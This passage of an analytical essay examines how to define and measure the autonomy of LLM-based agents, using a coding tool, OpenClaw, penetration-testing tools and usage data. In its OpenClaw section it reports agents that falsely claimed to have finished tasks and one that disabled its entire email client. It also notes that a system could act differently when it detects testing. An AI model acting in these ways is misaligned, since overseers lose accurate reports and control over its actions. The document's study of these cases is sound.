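The four versions of the coding tool use the same LLM and receive the same shipping bug, so any difference in their autonomy comes from the software around the model and what people leave to the tool. By Sifakis's five functions, the chat assistant and the workflow take over little of a programmer's job, the task agent takes over most of the work on one bug, and the standing agent takes over nearly all of it. The verdicts on the two agents depend, for example, on whether a prompt full of file contents counts as a model of the code. They also depend on the criterion, since none of the four versions is autonomous by Ferreira's test of retained authority.

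### The model, the harness or both

*From Language to Action* (2025), a review of LLM-based agents, attributes autonomy to the language models themselves because they perform tasks without detailed instructions, adapt their answers to the input and produce creative content independently. This can't explain why the four versions differ in autonomy, since they all contain the same model. If the model itself were autonomous, it would be as autonomous in a chat window, where it does nothing until someone pastes in an error message, as it is in the standing agent.

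The harness alone is no better a candidate, because without the model the standing agent is a loop that loads a list of bugs and cannot choose one. *Are You Sure?* (2026) divides an LLM-driven agent into a model that plans, tools that act, a component that turns files and web pages into structured input, and a memory, and it attributes the agent's intelligence to these parts working together. *Agentic Security* (2026), on LLM-driven security testing, also defines an agentic system as a combination, in which ordinary deterministic software surrounds the LLM's decisions.

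Sifakis (2026) divides an agent's environment into the World, everything outside the agent, and the Self, its hardware, its software and the knowledge that guides its decisions. Under this division, the model, the harness and the standing agent's notes are all part of the Self. The shop's source code belongs to the World, even if it is in the same folder as the notes.

Sifakis measures autonomy by what a machine has taken over from people, so the system has to exclude the people whose work it might take over, here the programmer. If we widened the boundary further to include the programmer, the chat assistant would perform all five functions, but so would any tool with a competent user.

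Even when the tool is judged as a whole, some decisions inside it count more than others. Suppose the standing agent's developers replace the model's choice of bug with a line of code that always picks the oldest one. The tool needs no more help than before, but it has lost goal management in Sifakis's sense, because the developers have made the choice in advance.

### Who performs the five functions

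Sifakis counts text as unstructured data alongside sensor readings, and an error message needs interpreting much as an image does. A coding tool's perception has to turn a message such as "expected 24.50, got 29.50" into the fact that the total includes a £5 shipping charge twice. With the chat assistant, the programmer selects the text and the model interprets it. The other three versions get their input without a programmer's help, though the workflow's perception is narrow because ordinary code reduces the test results to pass or fail. A tool that received only "pass" or "fail" would have no perception, because it would have nothing to interpret.

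Reflection would give the tool a picture of the code base, including which functions add shipping, which tests cover them and what would break if one of them changed. The chat assistant relies on the programmer for this. The workflow's model may form a picture of the checkout code while it writes the patch, but nothing updates that picture when the tests fail, so a programmer has to work out what went wrong. In the two agents, file contents and test results build up in the prompt. A tool clearly lacks reflection if it renames a function and then keeps calling it by its old name.

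Goal management is mainly the choice of which bug to fix. The programmer chooses for the chat assistant, the workflow takes reports as they arrive, and a person assigns the task agent its bug. The task agent has to balance some goals, since it must stop the double charge without breaking anything else, but only the standing agent chooses what to work on. Its developers could shuffle the backlog to check whether it compares the bugs. If it took the top bug each time, it would only be following the order of the list.

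All four versions plan a little, because a patch can involve several edits that have to fit together. Beyond that, the programmer chooses the order of the steps with the chat assistant, the workflow's developers chose it before the bug existed, and the model chooses it in the two agents. An agent that ran the same commands in the same order for every bug would not be planning its steps, even if that order usually worked.

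Self-adaptation would mean that a tool revises its goals or how it works. If the chat assistant keeps misunderstanding, the programmer changes the request, and if the workflow's categories don't fit, its developers change them. The task agent can give up on a failed patch and try another, and the standing agent can also write down a lesson for the next job. If reviewers rejected ten patches for the same reason and the agent submitted an eleventh like them, that would suggest it lacked self-adaptation.

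| Function | Chat assistant | Workflow | Task agent | Standing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Shared: programmer selects the text, model interprets it | Machine, for the bug report | Machine | Machine |
| Reflection | Programmer | Mostly people | Machine, if the LLM and its prompt provide a model | Machine, on the same condition |
| Goal management | Programmer | None: reports arrive in turn | Person who assigns the bug | Machine, within the backlog |
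| Planning | Programmer, apart from the edit itself | Developers, in advance | Machine | Machine |
| Self-adaptation | Programmer | Developers, between runs | People, unless a retry counts | Machine, if its notes change its goals |

A tool can move towards the right of the table as its users delegate more. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) points out that interactive systems become more like autonomous ones as users delegate larger tasks, and that the two converge when the user delegates the whole job. However, asking the chat assistant to fix the entire checkout makes it a task agent only if it also has a harness that can read and change the files.

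### Is the text in the prompt a model of the code?

When the task agent is halfway through fixing the shipping bug, its prompt contains the bug report, the files it has read, the commands it has run and their results. A model in Sifakis's sense has to represent the present state of the environment and the changes that could come next, not just store information. Sifakis also wants the model to be faithful and fresh.

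The text alone doesn't meet this standard. It may contain the checkout file as it was at step 4 and an edit from step 9, without marking the older version as out of date. If a colleague changes the file at step 12, the prompt doesn't include the change until the agent reads the file again. A list of past events also doesn't show what would happen next. *Are You Sure?* classes the prompt as an agent's short-term memory, which seems right for the text by itself.

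But the LLM processes this text before every action, and together they may serve as a model. Suppose the gift-card code uses the same shipping function as the checkout. The agent has read both, and when it changes the function, it also adjusts the gift-card code before any test has failed. It could hardly respond to a consequence that hasn't happened yet without some representation of how the two pieces of code depend on each other.

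The agent's planning is another reason to think it has a model. A planner needs one, and nobody gives the task agent a map of the shop's code the way the porter gave the hospital robot a map. So if the agent really plans, it must have built a model itself.

Taking steps that help only later is some evidence that an agent plans, rather than only producing a likely next command. For example, writing a test that reproduces the double charge fixes nothing, but the agent will need the test once it has changed the code. The model might still have picked up this habit from programmers' work in its training data. Unusual code would provide better evidence, because the usual habits don't work there and the agent has to work out a different order of steps.

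A coding agent may also need less of a model of its environment than a car does. A car has to predict whether it will hit a pedestrian, whereas the agent can make an edit, run the tests and undo the edit if they fail. The agent would still have to predict the result of an action it can't undo, such as emailing 5,000 customers about refunds.

Sifakis himself wrote in 2018 that software with no direct contact with the physical world, such as the video encoder, needs only to handle complex goals and some uncertainty to be autonomous. Taken literally, this would make perception and reflection almost irrelevant to whether the coding tool is autonomous.

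That goes too far for a large code base. A chess robot can see the whole board, but a code base may be too big for the prompt, other programmers keep changing it, and the agent can't see everything the code depends on, such as a payment company's servers. In these respects a code base is more like a street than a chessboard, so reflection matters. The two agents seem to perform it, at least for the part of the code they have read.

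### Is a retry self-adaptation?

Suppose the task agent's first patch removes a line that adds shipping, but another test then fails. The agent restores the line and edits a different one. Sifakis's short description of self-adaptation might cover this, because it includes adjusting behaviour through learning and reasoning. In his detailed account, however, self-adaptation directs goal management, either by changing parameters that affect which goals the agent chooses or by adding or removing a goal. The retry does neither, because the agent keeps its goal of stopping the double charge and replaces only the plan that failed. This is ordinary planning with new information, as when the hospital robot takes a longer route because someone has shut a door.

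A change of method is harder to judge. After two failed patches, the agent might stop editing and record every charge the checkout makes before it tries again. It would then have changed how it plans as well as the plan itself, and Sifakis's short description includes changes to the planning process. A task agent that often did this would deserve some credit for self-adaptation, though it would lose what it had learned when the session ended.

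Researchers who study self-adaptive systems would also exclude the plain retry, but their reason is that it changes the shop's code and leaves the tool's own configuration alone. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes an analyser, which explores and evaluates a system's possible configurations, and a planner, which selects the best one. The agent would be self-adaptive in this sense if it compared several ways of running itself, such as using a slower model or testing only the checkout, and switched to the best one.

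Nisioti and colleagues distinguish simple adaptation, which depends on what is in an LLM's context, from more structural adaptation, such as when an agent assesses its own experiences and retrains its model on the best ones. The standing agent's notes fall between the two, because they leave the model unchanged but remain after the job ends.

Whether the notes count as self-adaptation in Sifakis's sense depends on what they change. Suppose reviewers reject three of the agent's payment patches in a row, and it makes a note to leave payment bugs to people. That note removes goals from the agent's set, which is one of the changes Sifakis describes. A note about how to start the test program would make the agent faster but not affect its goals.

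### Verdicts on the four versions

Give each version a 1 for every function that the machine mostly performs by itself. The entries are in the same order as before: perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation. Assume that the LLM and its prompt together provide a model, that a retry isn't self-adaptation, and that the standing agent's notes do affect its goals. The profiles are then:

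Chat assistant = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
Workflow = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
Task agent = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0)
Standing agent = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

Each version performs every function of the previous one and at least one more, so the partial order ranks all four whether or not planning matters more than perception. Strictly, the order applies only to systems with identical goals, so this ranking covers their work on the shipping bug but not the standing agent's larger job of clearing the backlog.

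| Reading of the threshold | Chat assistant | Workflow | Task agent | Standing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function is enough | Not autonomous, unless shared perception counts | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| All five needed | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous, on the assumptions above |
| Matter of degree | Very low | Low | Intermediate | Full, on the assumptions above |

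The most generous reading gives an implausible result for the workflow, because it would make any program autonomous if it used an LLM to sort incoming messages, even if people did everything else. On the strict reading, the standing agent qualifies only if its notes do more than help it work faster. Otherwise it has only four of the required functions. Reviewers can also reject its patches, so it would not qualify if Harel and colleagues didn't allow a little human intervention. The matter-of-degree reading gives the most sensible results here.

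Sifakis's 2018 preprint sorts agents by how intricately they interact with their environment, not by how autonomous they are, and lists intelligent personal assistants among the simplest. He calls these simplest agents "transformational", meaning that the relation between input and output is enough to describe what they do. Game-playing agents are in the same class, although his chess robot chooses goals and plans.

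The description fits the chat assistant, which turns one text into another, but not the task agent, whose output changes files that it reads later. Sifakis's more demanding classes are for agents that process streams of data or interact continuously with a physical environment, so a program that edits files for six hours doesn't clearly fit any class on his list. In 2026 he counts even a chatbot that answers a customer's question as an agent, though not necessarily an autonomous one, with a mission and means such as access to a knowledge base.

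### Goals, upkeep and authority

The next table applies four other criteria to the same tools.

| Criterion | Chat assistant | Workflow | Task agent | Standing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without direct intervention | No | Yes, until a test fails | Yes, once it has its bug | Yes, between reviews |
| Goals of its own | None | None | Derives subgoals | Also chooses among given goals; may adopt new ones |
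| Self-maintenance | None | None | By fixed rule | By fixed rule |
| Retained authority (Ferreira) | Delegated system | Delegated system | Delegated agent | Delegated agent |

The workflow does better on the criterion of direct intervention than on Sifakis's functions. If its first patch passes the tests, it has produced a fix with no more help than the task agent needed. Russell and Norvig would instead judge each tool by how much of its behaviour comes from its own experience. The standing agent's notes are the clearest example of such experience, because the model learned most of what it knows before anyone put it in the tool.

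The standing agent could adopt a new goal through its notes. For example, it might keep making the search page faster long after people have closed every bug about search. None of the four versions has goals grounded in its own needs, because a failed patch doesn't threaten the tool's existence.

A full context window may be a coding tool's closest equivalent of a low battery. *Agentic Security* describes a system that ran out of context because nobody had thought to monitor its usage. Codex avoids this by shortening its history at a set limit, and the two agents could do the same. But this is a fixed rule, like the one followed by the vacuum with only one charger. To meet Sifakis's 2026 requirement, an agent would have to detect that its prompt was filling up and then choose whether to summarise it, finish the current fix first or hand part of the work to a fresh session. A standing agent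 can therefore perform all five of the original functions and still fall short of full autonomy in his later account.

By Ferreira's test, people at the shop hold a mandate over every version, because they can withdraw the bug or tell the tool to do something else. The standing agent is therefore no more autonomous than the task agent. The chat assistant and the workflow lack the standing commitments that Ferreira requires of an agent, so they are only delegated systems.

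### Two ratings for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects an LLM to messaging services, stored memory and a computer's command line. It is closer to the standing agent than to the other versions. One published study puts its agents at level 2, while another puts the software as high as level 4.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six OpenClaw agents fail. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email and run any command. Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents appeared to be at Mirsky's level 2. The agents could carry out subtasks such as sending email and managing files, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner, as level 3 requires. Mirsky is a co-author, so a misreading of the scale is unlikely.

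In one case, an agent was supposed to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email client completely, without properly checking that the information was gone. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed otherwise, and an agent that makes this mistake can't detect when it should ask for help.

The agents also took less initiative than their software allowed. OpenClaw can prompt an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, and agents can edit their own instruction files, so an agent could write itself a list of steps and work through it for days. But people started most actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may have contributed, but Shapira and colleagues saw no change after they updated it. The agents ran on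 Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, so newer models might behave differently in the same harness.

In *ASTELD*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) classified the same software but assessed the platform as a whole, using documents, source code and published security assessments. They adapted their scale from Interface's. At level 2 a person approves each action, at level 3 the agent acts within a set scope, and at level 4 it breaks down complex goals and carries them out from start to finish. They rated OpenClaw at level 2 by design, because it asks for approval before actions such as running commands, but at level 4 in typical use, because many people choose "allow always", which approves all later actions of the same type.

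The two ratings are compatible because level 2 means different things on the two scales. Shapira and colleagues placed no restrictions on the agents' use of tools, so those agents would probably be at level 3 or 4 on Li and colleagues' scale. A reader who took "level 2" to mean that a person had approved every command would badly misjudge them. Choosing "allow always" would not raise an agent above Mirsky's level 2, because it gives the agent more freedom without helping it recognise its limits.

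Li and colleagues' level 4 also seems to require some ability, since an agent has to carry out complex goals from start to finish, and changing a setting can't provide that ability. Their rating for typical use therefore depends on OpenClaw being able to do the work once people stop approving each step. The failures in the other study are a reason to doubt that it can.

Their treatment of level 2 is also awkward, because they define an autonomous AI agent partly by its freedom to act without approval at each step, which a level 2 agent lacks. OpenClaw may still meet the definition when people use it as designed, because it asks for approval only before certain actions.

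Li and colleagues also rated seven other platforms. They put n8n and Dify, which are mainly for building workflows, at level 3, above OpenClaw as designed. This makes sense if the scale measures how often a tool has to ask a person, because a workflow can run within its set scope without asking. Sifakis's functions would probably reverse the order, because people plan a workflow's steps in advance, while an OpenClaw agent chooses its own steps even if it needs permission for each one.

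### "Fully autonomous" security testing

The same disagreement has arisen over tools for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its computers to find weaknesses. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) call their LLM-driven prototype fully autonomous because it plans and carries out a test of a simulated company network without human interaction. They don't consider the earlier tool PentestGPT fully autonomous, because a person has to carry out the steps its model suggests.

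They acknowledge that people choose the network to be tested, and they conclude that safety concerns make human oversight necessary. They can consistently call the prototype fully autonomous if the term means only that it needs no help during a run, not that people should leave it unsupervised.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) uses a stricter standard from robotics. Automation carries out predefined tasks, whereas an autonomous system adapts to situations it was not explicitly programmed to handle. The paper modifies the SAE levels to rate tools by whether they can plan, scan for weaknesses, exploit them and apply countermeasures. PentestGPT is at level 2. CAI, which Mayoral-Vilches helped to develop, is meant to reach level 4, and no existing tool reaches level 5.

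Happe and Cito's prototype finds and exploits weaknesses but doesn't fix them, so it would probably be at level 3, which Mayoral-Vilches calls "semi-automated". The prototype could be fully autonomous by one standard and semi-automated by the other, even if everyone agrees on what it did.

Mayoral-Vilches mainly objected to claims about XBOW, a commercial tool that reached the top of a leaderboard for finding security flaws. Its maker said it was fully autonomous and needed no human input, but the company's staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a person who can veto a system's output at any point is part of its decisions, which rules out level 5.

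This is a fair objection to the claim that XBOW needed no human input, but it doesn't follow from the definition of autonomy as adaptation. A tool could adapt to every surprise in a test and still have someone read its report at the end. XBOW's maker said the review was there to comply with the leaderboard's policy on automated tools, so the review doesn't by itself show that the tool couldn't continue alone. Mayoral-Vilches also wants the review because people filter out false findings.

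The levels combine the two standards. Levels 4 and 5 include the same four tasks and differ mainly in how much oversight people keep and how widely the system can work. XBOW's placement isn't entirely consistent. Mayoral-Vilches puts it at levels 3 to 4, but also argues that a system that requires human approvals can be at level 3 at most.

### Two agents that design material models

In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) judge each agent in their pipeline separately. The pipeline produces models that predict how materials such as rubber and skin respond to stretching or compression. One agent, the Creator, writes a model as a computer program. Another, the Inspector, checks the model against nine physical constraints and sends it back if it finds a violation.

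The Creator is described as "constrained but expressive" and the Inspector as "semi-autonomous". Program code fixes the order of the agents' turns, and people wrote the checking tools in advance. But the Creator chooses the model's structure and how to train it. The Inspector's verdicts determine how many revisions the Creator must make, and in one version of the pipeline the Inspector also decides which checking tools to use.

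The pipeline is close to a workflow, because the agents can't change the sequence of steps. The Creator is mostly free in what it produces, much as the model in the coding workflow can write any patch when the program prompts it for one. This freedom would count for little under Sifakis's functions, since people chose the goal and planned the process. The Inspector has slightly more influence over the process, because it can start another round.

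Tacke and colleagues deliberately limited the agents' autonomy to what current LLMs can do reliably. When Claude Opus 4.7 ran the pipeline, adding the Inspector raised the share of generated models that passed numerical checks of all the constraints from 90% to 95%. With Kimi K2.5, the share went up from 47% to 60%. Because about one in ten of the stronger LLM's uninspected models broke a constraint, the researchers considered it unsafe to let the Creator decide whether an inspection was needed.

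They also tested whether the Inspector could judge its own limits, by giving it the checking tools and telling it to use them only when unsure. Opus usually called one or two tools, but its share of valid models fell from 95% to 93%, partly because it was sometimes wrongly confident and didn't check. Kimi called either every tool or none, and its share rose from 60% to 83%. Kimi had much more room to improve, so its larger gain doesn't show that it was the better judge. Opus's selective use of the tools looked like an agent recognising its limits, but it still missed some cases where it needed help.

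## What counts as evidence of autonomy

Two people who share a criterion can still disagree about a tool if neither knows the relevant facts. If autonomy requires choosing among goals, for example, someone has to find out whether the standing agent compares the bugs in its backlog or takes whichever comes first. Researchers look for such facts in an agent's code, its results when it works without help, and records of how people use it.

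### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score an agent by reading its harness code, without running it. They focus on "decision autonomy", an AI system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. They rate five attributes at three levels each. Two of these, actions and environment, determine how much impact an agent can have. The other three concern oversight: orchestration (how the code controls the flow of work between agents), whether a person takes part, and observability (how easily people can see what is happening).

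They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for LLM-driven agents that exchange messages. Three researchers scored each application and then agreed on a result. The table gives the number of applications at each level in brackets.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools (2) | Can run any code (8) |
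| Environment | Sealed off, with limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | Sealed off from the computer it runs on (2) | Open access to the internet and that computer (7) |
| Orchestration | Fixed in advance (2) | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges (5) | No limit (3) |
| Human in the loop | Always consults a person (2) | Consults a person about when to stop, or varies between agents (1) | Never consults a person (7) |
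| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Many of the scores depend on a single setting. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and an application that uses "never" gets the highest score for human involvement. An application also gets the highest score for orchestration if its developers set no maximum number of exchanges. An application's five scores can differ. GPT-Academic, for example, scored highest on actions, environment and orchestration but lowest on human involvement, because it always consults its user.

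The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that AutoGen's settings don't cover. Eight of the ten applications also ended up at the same level for actions, which tends to lower kappa because raters would often have agreed by chance.

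Code is good evidence of what a harness permits. It can show that a workflow's steps are fixed or that an agent can't reach the internet, without the risk of running the agent. It is weaker evidence of how closely people will supervise the agent. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" ask for human input can still continue after a delay if its developers gave it an automatic reply, and one agent can talk to the user while it directs many others that consult nobody. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click, which the setting alone can't answer.

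Code can't show whether an agent will use the freedom it has. In a two-week test, OpenClaw agents could have written themselves instructions and worked for days, but they usually asked people what to do.

### The length of task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do without help is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should have a given success rate. If an agent's 50% horizon is four hours, it should complete about half of the tasks that would take an expert four hours, though the agent itself might need only twenty minutes.

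METR gives the same tasks to people and agents and fits a curve to the results. In its original method, the chance that an agent completes a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, so a headline figure can make an agent seem much more dependable than it is.

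Horizons have grown quickly. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, though Cotra warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) against taking the number literally. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

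The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92.

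The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. An agent's time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

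The kind of task matters too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A long horizon is good evidence that an agent can do many steps of a task by itself and recover from its mistakes. But the testers choose the goal and decide what counts as success, so the result shows very little about goal management. A workflow whose developers planned every step could also have a long horizon.

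### Unaided work at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents on work that its researchers actually give them. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success ranged from 25% for writing the complex code that runs finished models to 79% for checking on training runs.

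This comes closer to measuring autonomy than a time horizon does, because it counts help from people in real work. But a task can fall outside the 46% either because the agent failed or because a researcher stepped in. If researchers became busier and stopped checking on agents that would have succeeded anyway, the rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. The rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Since March, they may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would raise the rate, or started delegating more ambitious ones, which would lower it.

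In the September instalment of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, so the success rate alone would overstate how much the agents did unaided. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, which suggests that researchers still made most of the decisions about what to work on.

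### Records of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of millions of interactions to study how much freedom people give agents. Some of the records came from Claude Code, and the rest came from other companies' software built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code usually worked for only about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile run length, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic took this as a sign that users' growing trust and product improvements had contributed, as well as better models.

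Running time is a crude measure of autonomy. If faster computers halved the length of every run, Claude Code would appear half as autonomous while doing the same work. Running times are also not comparable with METR's time horizons, which describe how long the work would take a person. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly five hours by that measure. Anthropic points out that METR's tests exclude the questions and interruptions that end many runs in practice.

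Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Counting approvals therefore suggests that Claude Code becomes more autonomous as users gain experience, while counting interruptions suggests the opposite. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking each action in advance and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although they may also give it harder tasks that need more correction.

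The agent's behavior also affects these figures. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A model that asked fewer questions would run for longer, but it might ask fewer only because it was worse at noticing unclear instructions.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents in other companies' software. People seemed to be involved in 73% of them in some way. This is probably an overestimate, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, though it also couldn't detect people who reviewed the work later.

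Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each prompt led to around ten actions. People whom a classifier rated as experts in the task got about 12 actions per prompt, while novices got five, so the same tool did more by itself for some users than for others.

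These decision shares are more useful than running times for applying Sifakis's functions because they separate choosing what to do from doing it, but they depend on a model's reading of each transcript. The June study also left out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. These sessions include most agents like the standing agent, and presumably some of the most independent use.

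Usage records show how much people left to an agent in particular circumstances, but not what it would have done with more freedom. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and its own staff's use of Claude Code provides some support for this. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But no record can show how the runs that people interrupted would have ended.

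### Why capability is a poor measure of autonomy

Lassiter and Bent's survey of agent evaluations, published in September, defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists it as one of five dimensions, along with learning and the others from Bent's earlier scale. Lassiter and Bent criticize existing benchmarks for not matching these dimensions. For example, the nine benchmarks in one large leaderboard cover web navigation, scientific research, programming and customer service, but each measures a specific capability, such as solving competition programming problems.

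Researchers use capability tests to rate autonomy. Cihon and colleagues reproduce one scale, based on METR's 2024 evaluations, that ranges from completing tasks of a few minutes to completing tasks of weeks or months. The word "capacity" makes it easy to confuse capability with autonomy. An agent may have the capacity to work without guidance even when its users guide it constantly.

A navigation measure in the survey shows how a score can ignore guidance completely. It rates a robot over N attempts to reach a destination:

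SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Sᵢ is 1 if the robot arrives and 0 if it doesn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the distance the robot travels. A robot that travels 20 metres to a door 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that attempt. It could score 1 if a person told it where to turn, but it would be less independent. Testers can forbid such help, but then the test's rules determine how independently the robot works, and the score still measures only how well it finds the way.

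Suppose a local newspaper uses two agents. The weaker one labels old photographs with a place and a date. It works all night without approval, because a wrong label does little harm and is easy to correct. The stronger one investigates the accounts of local companies and can connect evidence across hundreds of documents. An editor approves every step, because one careless email to a source could ruin an investigation.

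| Evidence | Photograph agent | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-input setting in the code | Never | Always |
| 50% time horizon | 20 minutes | 30 hours |
| Longest run without a person | 9 hours | 4 minutes |

The photograph agent can run for nine hours despite its short time horizon because it does thousands of easy tasks in a row. The accounts agent would rank far higher on a capability test, but the photograph agent would rank higher based on the code and the records of use. All of this evidence can be correct because the time horizon is relevant to whether the newspaper could safely give the accounts agent more freedom, while the other two rows are relevant to how much freedom each agent has now.

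### Sifakis on behaviour and knowledge

All this evidence concerns what an agent may do or what it does. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis objects that evaluators rely too much on behaviour to assess properties such as ethics and responsibility. He says that trustworthy agency also requires intentional action and the ability to understand applicable norms. His argument is about trust, but it also affects autonomy because his revised architecture makes norms part of the agent.

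The argument seems to be that an agent's trustworthiness depends partly on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, and that observing its behaviour doesn't show whether it uses that knowledge properly, because two agents can behave in the same way while using different knowledge, or none. For example, one car might stop at a red light because it represents the rule, while another stops because it has learned to copy the car in front. An examiner who watched both in heavy traffic would give them the same mark, but the second car might not stop on an empty road.

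Behaviour is stronger evidence of what a person knows than of what a neural network has learned. A driving examiner can judge a learner in less than an hour, from behaviour alone, because the examiner can assume that learners think in broadly similar ways. A learner who stops at several red lights almost certainly knows the rule. Nobody can make that assumption about a neural network trained on examples, which Sifakis considers opaque.

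### Do hidden states matter?

The natural reply is that a hidden state matters only if it changes behaviour somewhere. The copying car drives through a red light when no car is in front, so a test on an empty road would expose it. If two cars would do the same thing in every possible situation, other road users have no reason to care that only one car "understands" the rule. Reid and colleagues' definition of planning fits this reply well because it depends only on an agent's outputs.

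The reply is convincing as a claim about every possible situation, but evaluators can test only some of them. If a junction varied in just 30 ways, each with two possibilities, there would be more than a billion combinations. Rare failures are especially hard to find by observation. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate and engineers want 95% confidence that the rate is below Sifakis's figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without a single failure, they would need

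T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁸ hours

of driving, or about 34,000 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and the engineers might have to start again after a major change to the software. A system that could tell a test from ordinary use would cause a further problem, because it might behave differently in the two.

Sifakis is right that a good record in tests isn't enough, but this doesn't show that understanding is something more than behaviour. It may only mean that evaluators need a better way to predict behaviour they haven't observed.

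Inspecting a model's internals could help engineers decide what to test. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to detect a particular fact from a network's internal activity. A probe might find that the copying car's network registers the brake lights ahead but not the colour of the signal. Engineers would then have a reason to test the car on an empty road before it encountered one by chance.

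Finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. A car's network might represent the colour of the signal even if the car stops only in response to other traffic. To check, researchers could change the internal activity to represent green instead of red, leave the camera image unchanged, and see whether the car still stopped. They could use the same method on the coding agent that adjusted the gift-card code before any test failed. If removing its representation of the link between the two pieces of code made it leave the gift-card code alone, that would be strong evidence that it had been using a model of the code.

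These experiments still judge an internal state by its effect on behaviour, so they support the reply to Sifakis as much as they support him. A probe can also miss information that the network stores in an unexpected form, so a negative result doesn't prove that the information is absent. Even researchers who fully understood the model would have to look elsewhere to learn whether the harness asks for approval or who has the right to stop the agent. Sifakis treats accountability for an agent's actions as a separate, institutional question, and no measurement of the agent can answer it.

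## Autonomy in law and official definitions

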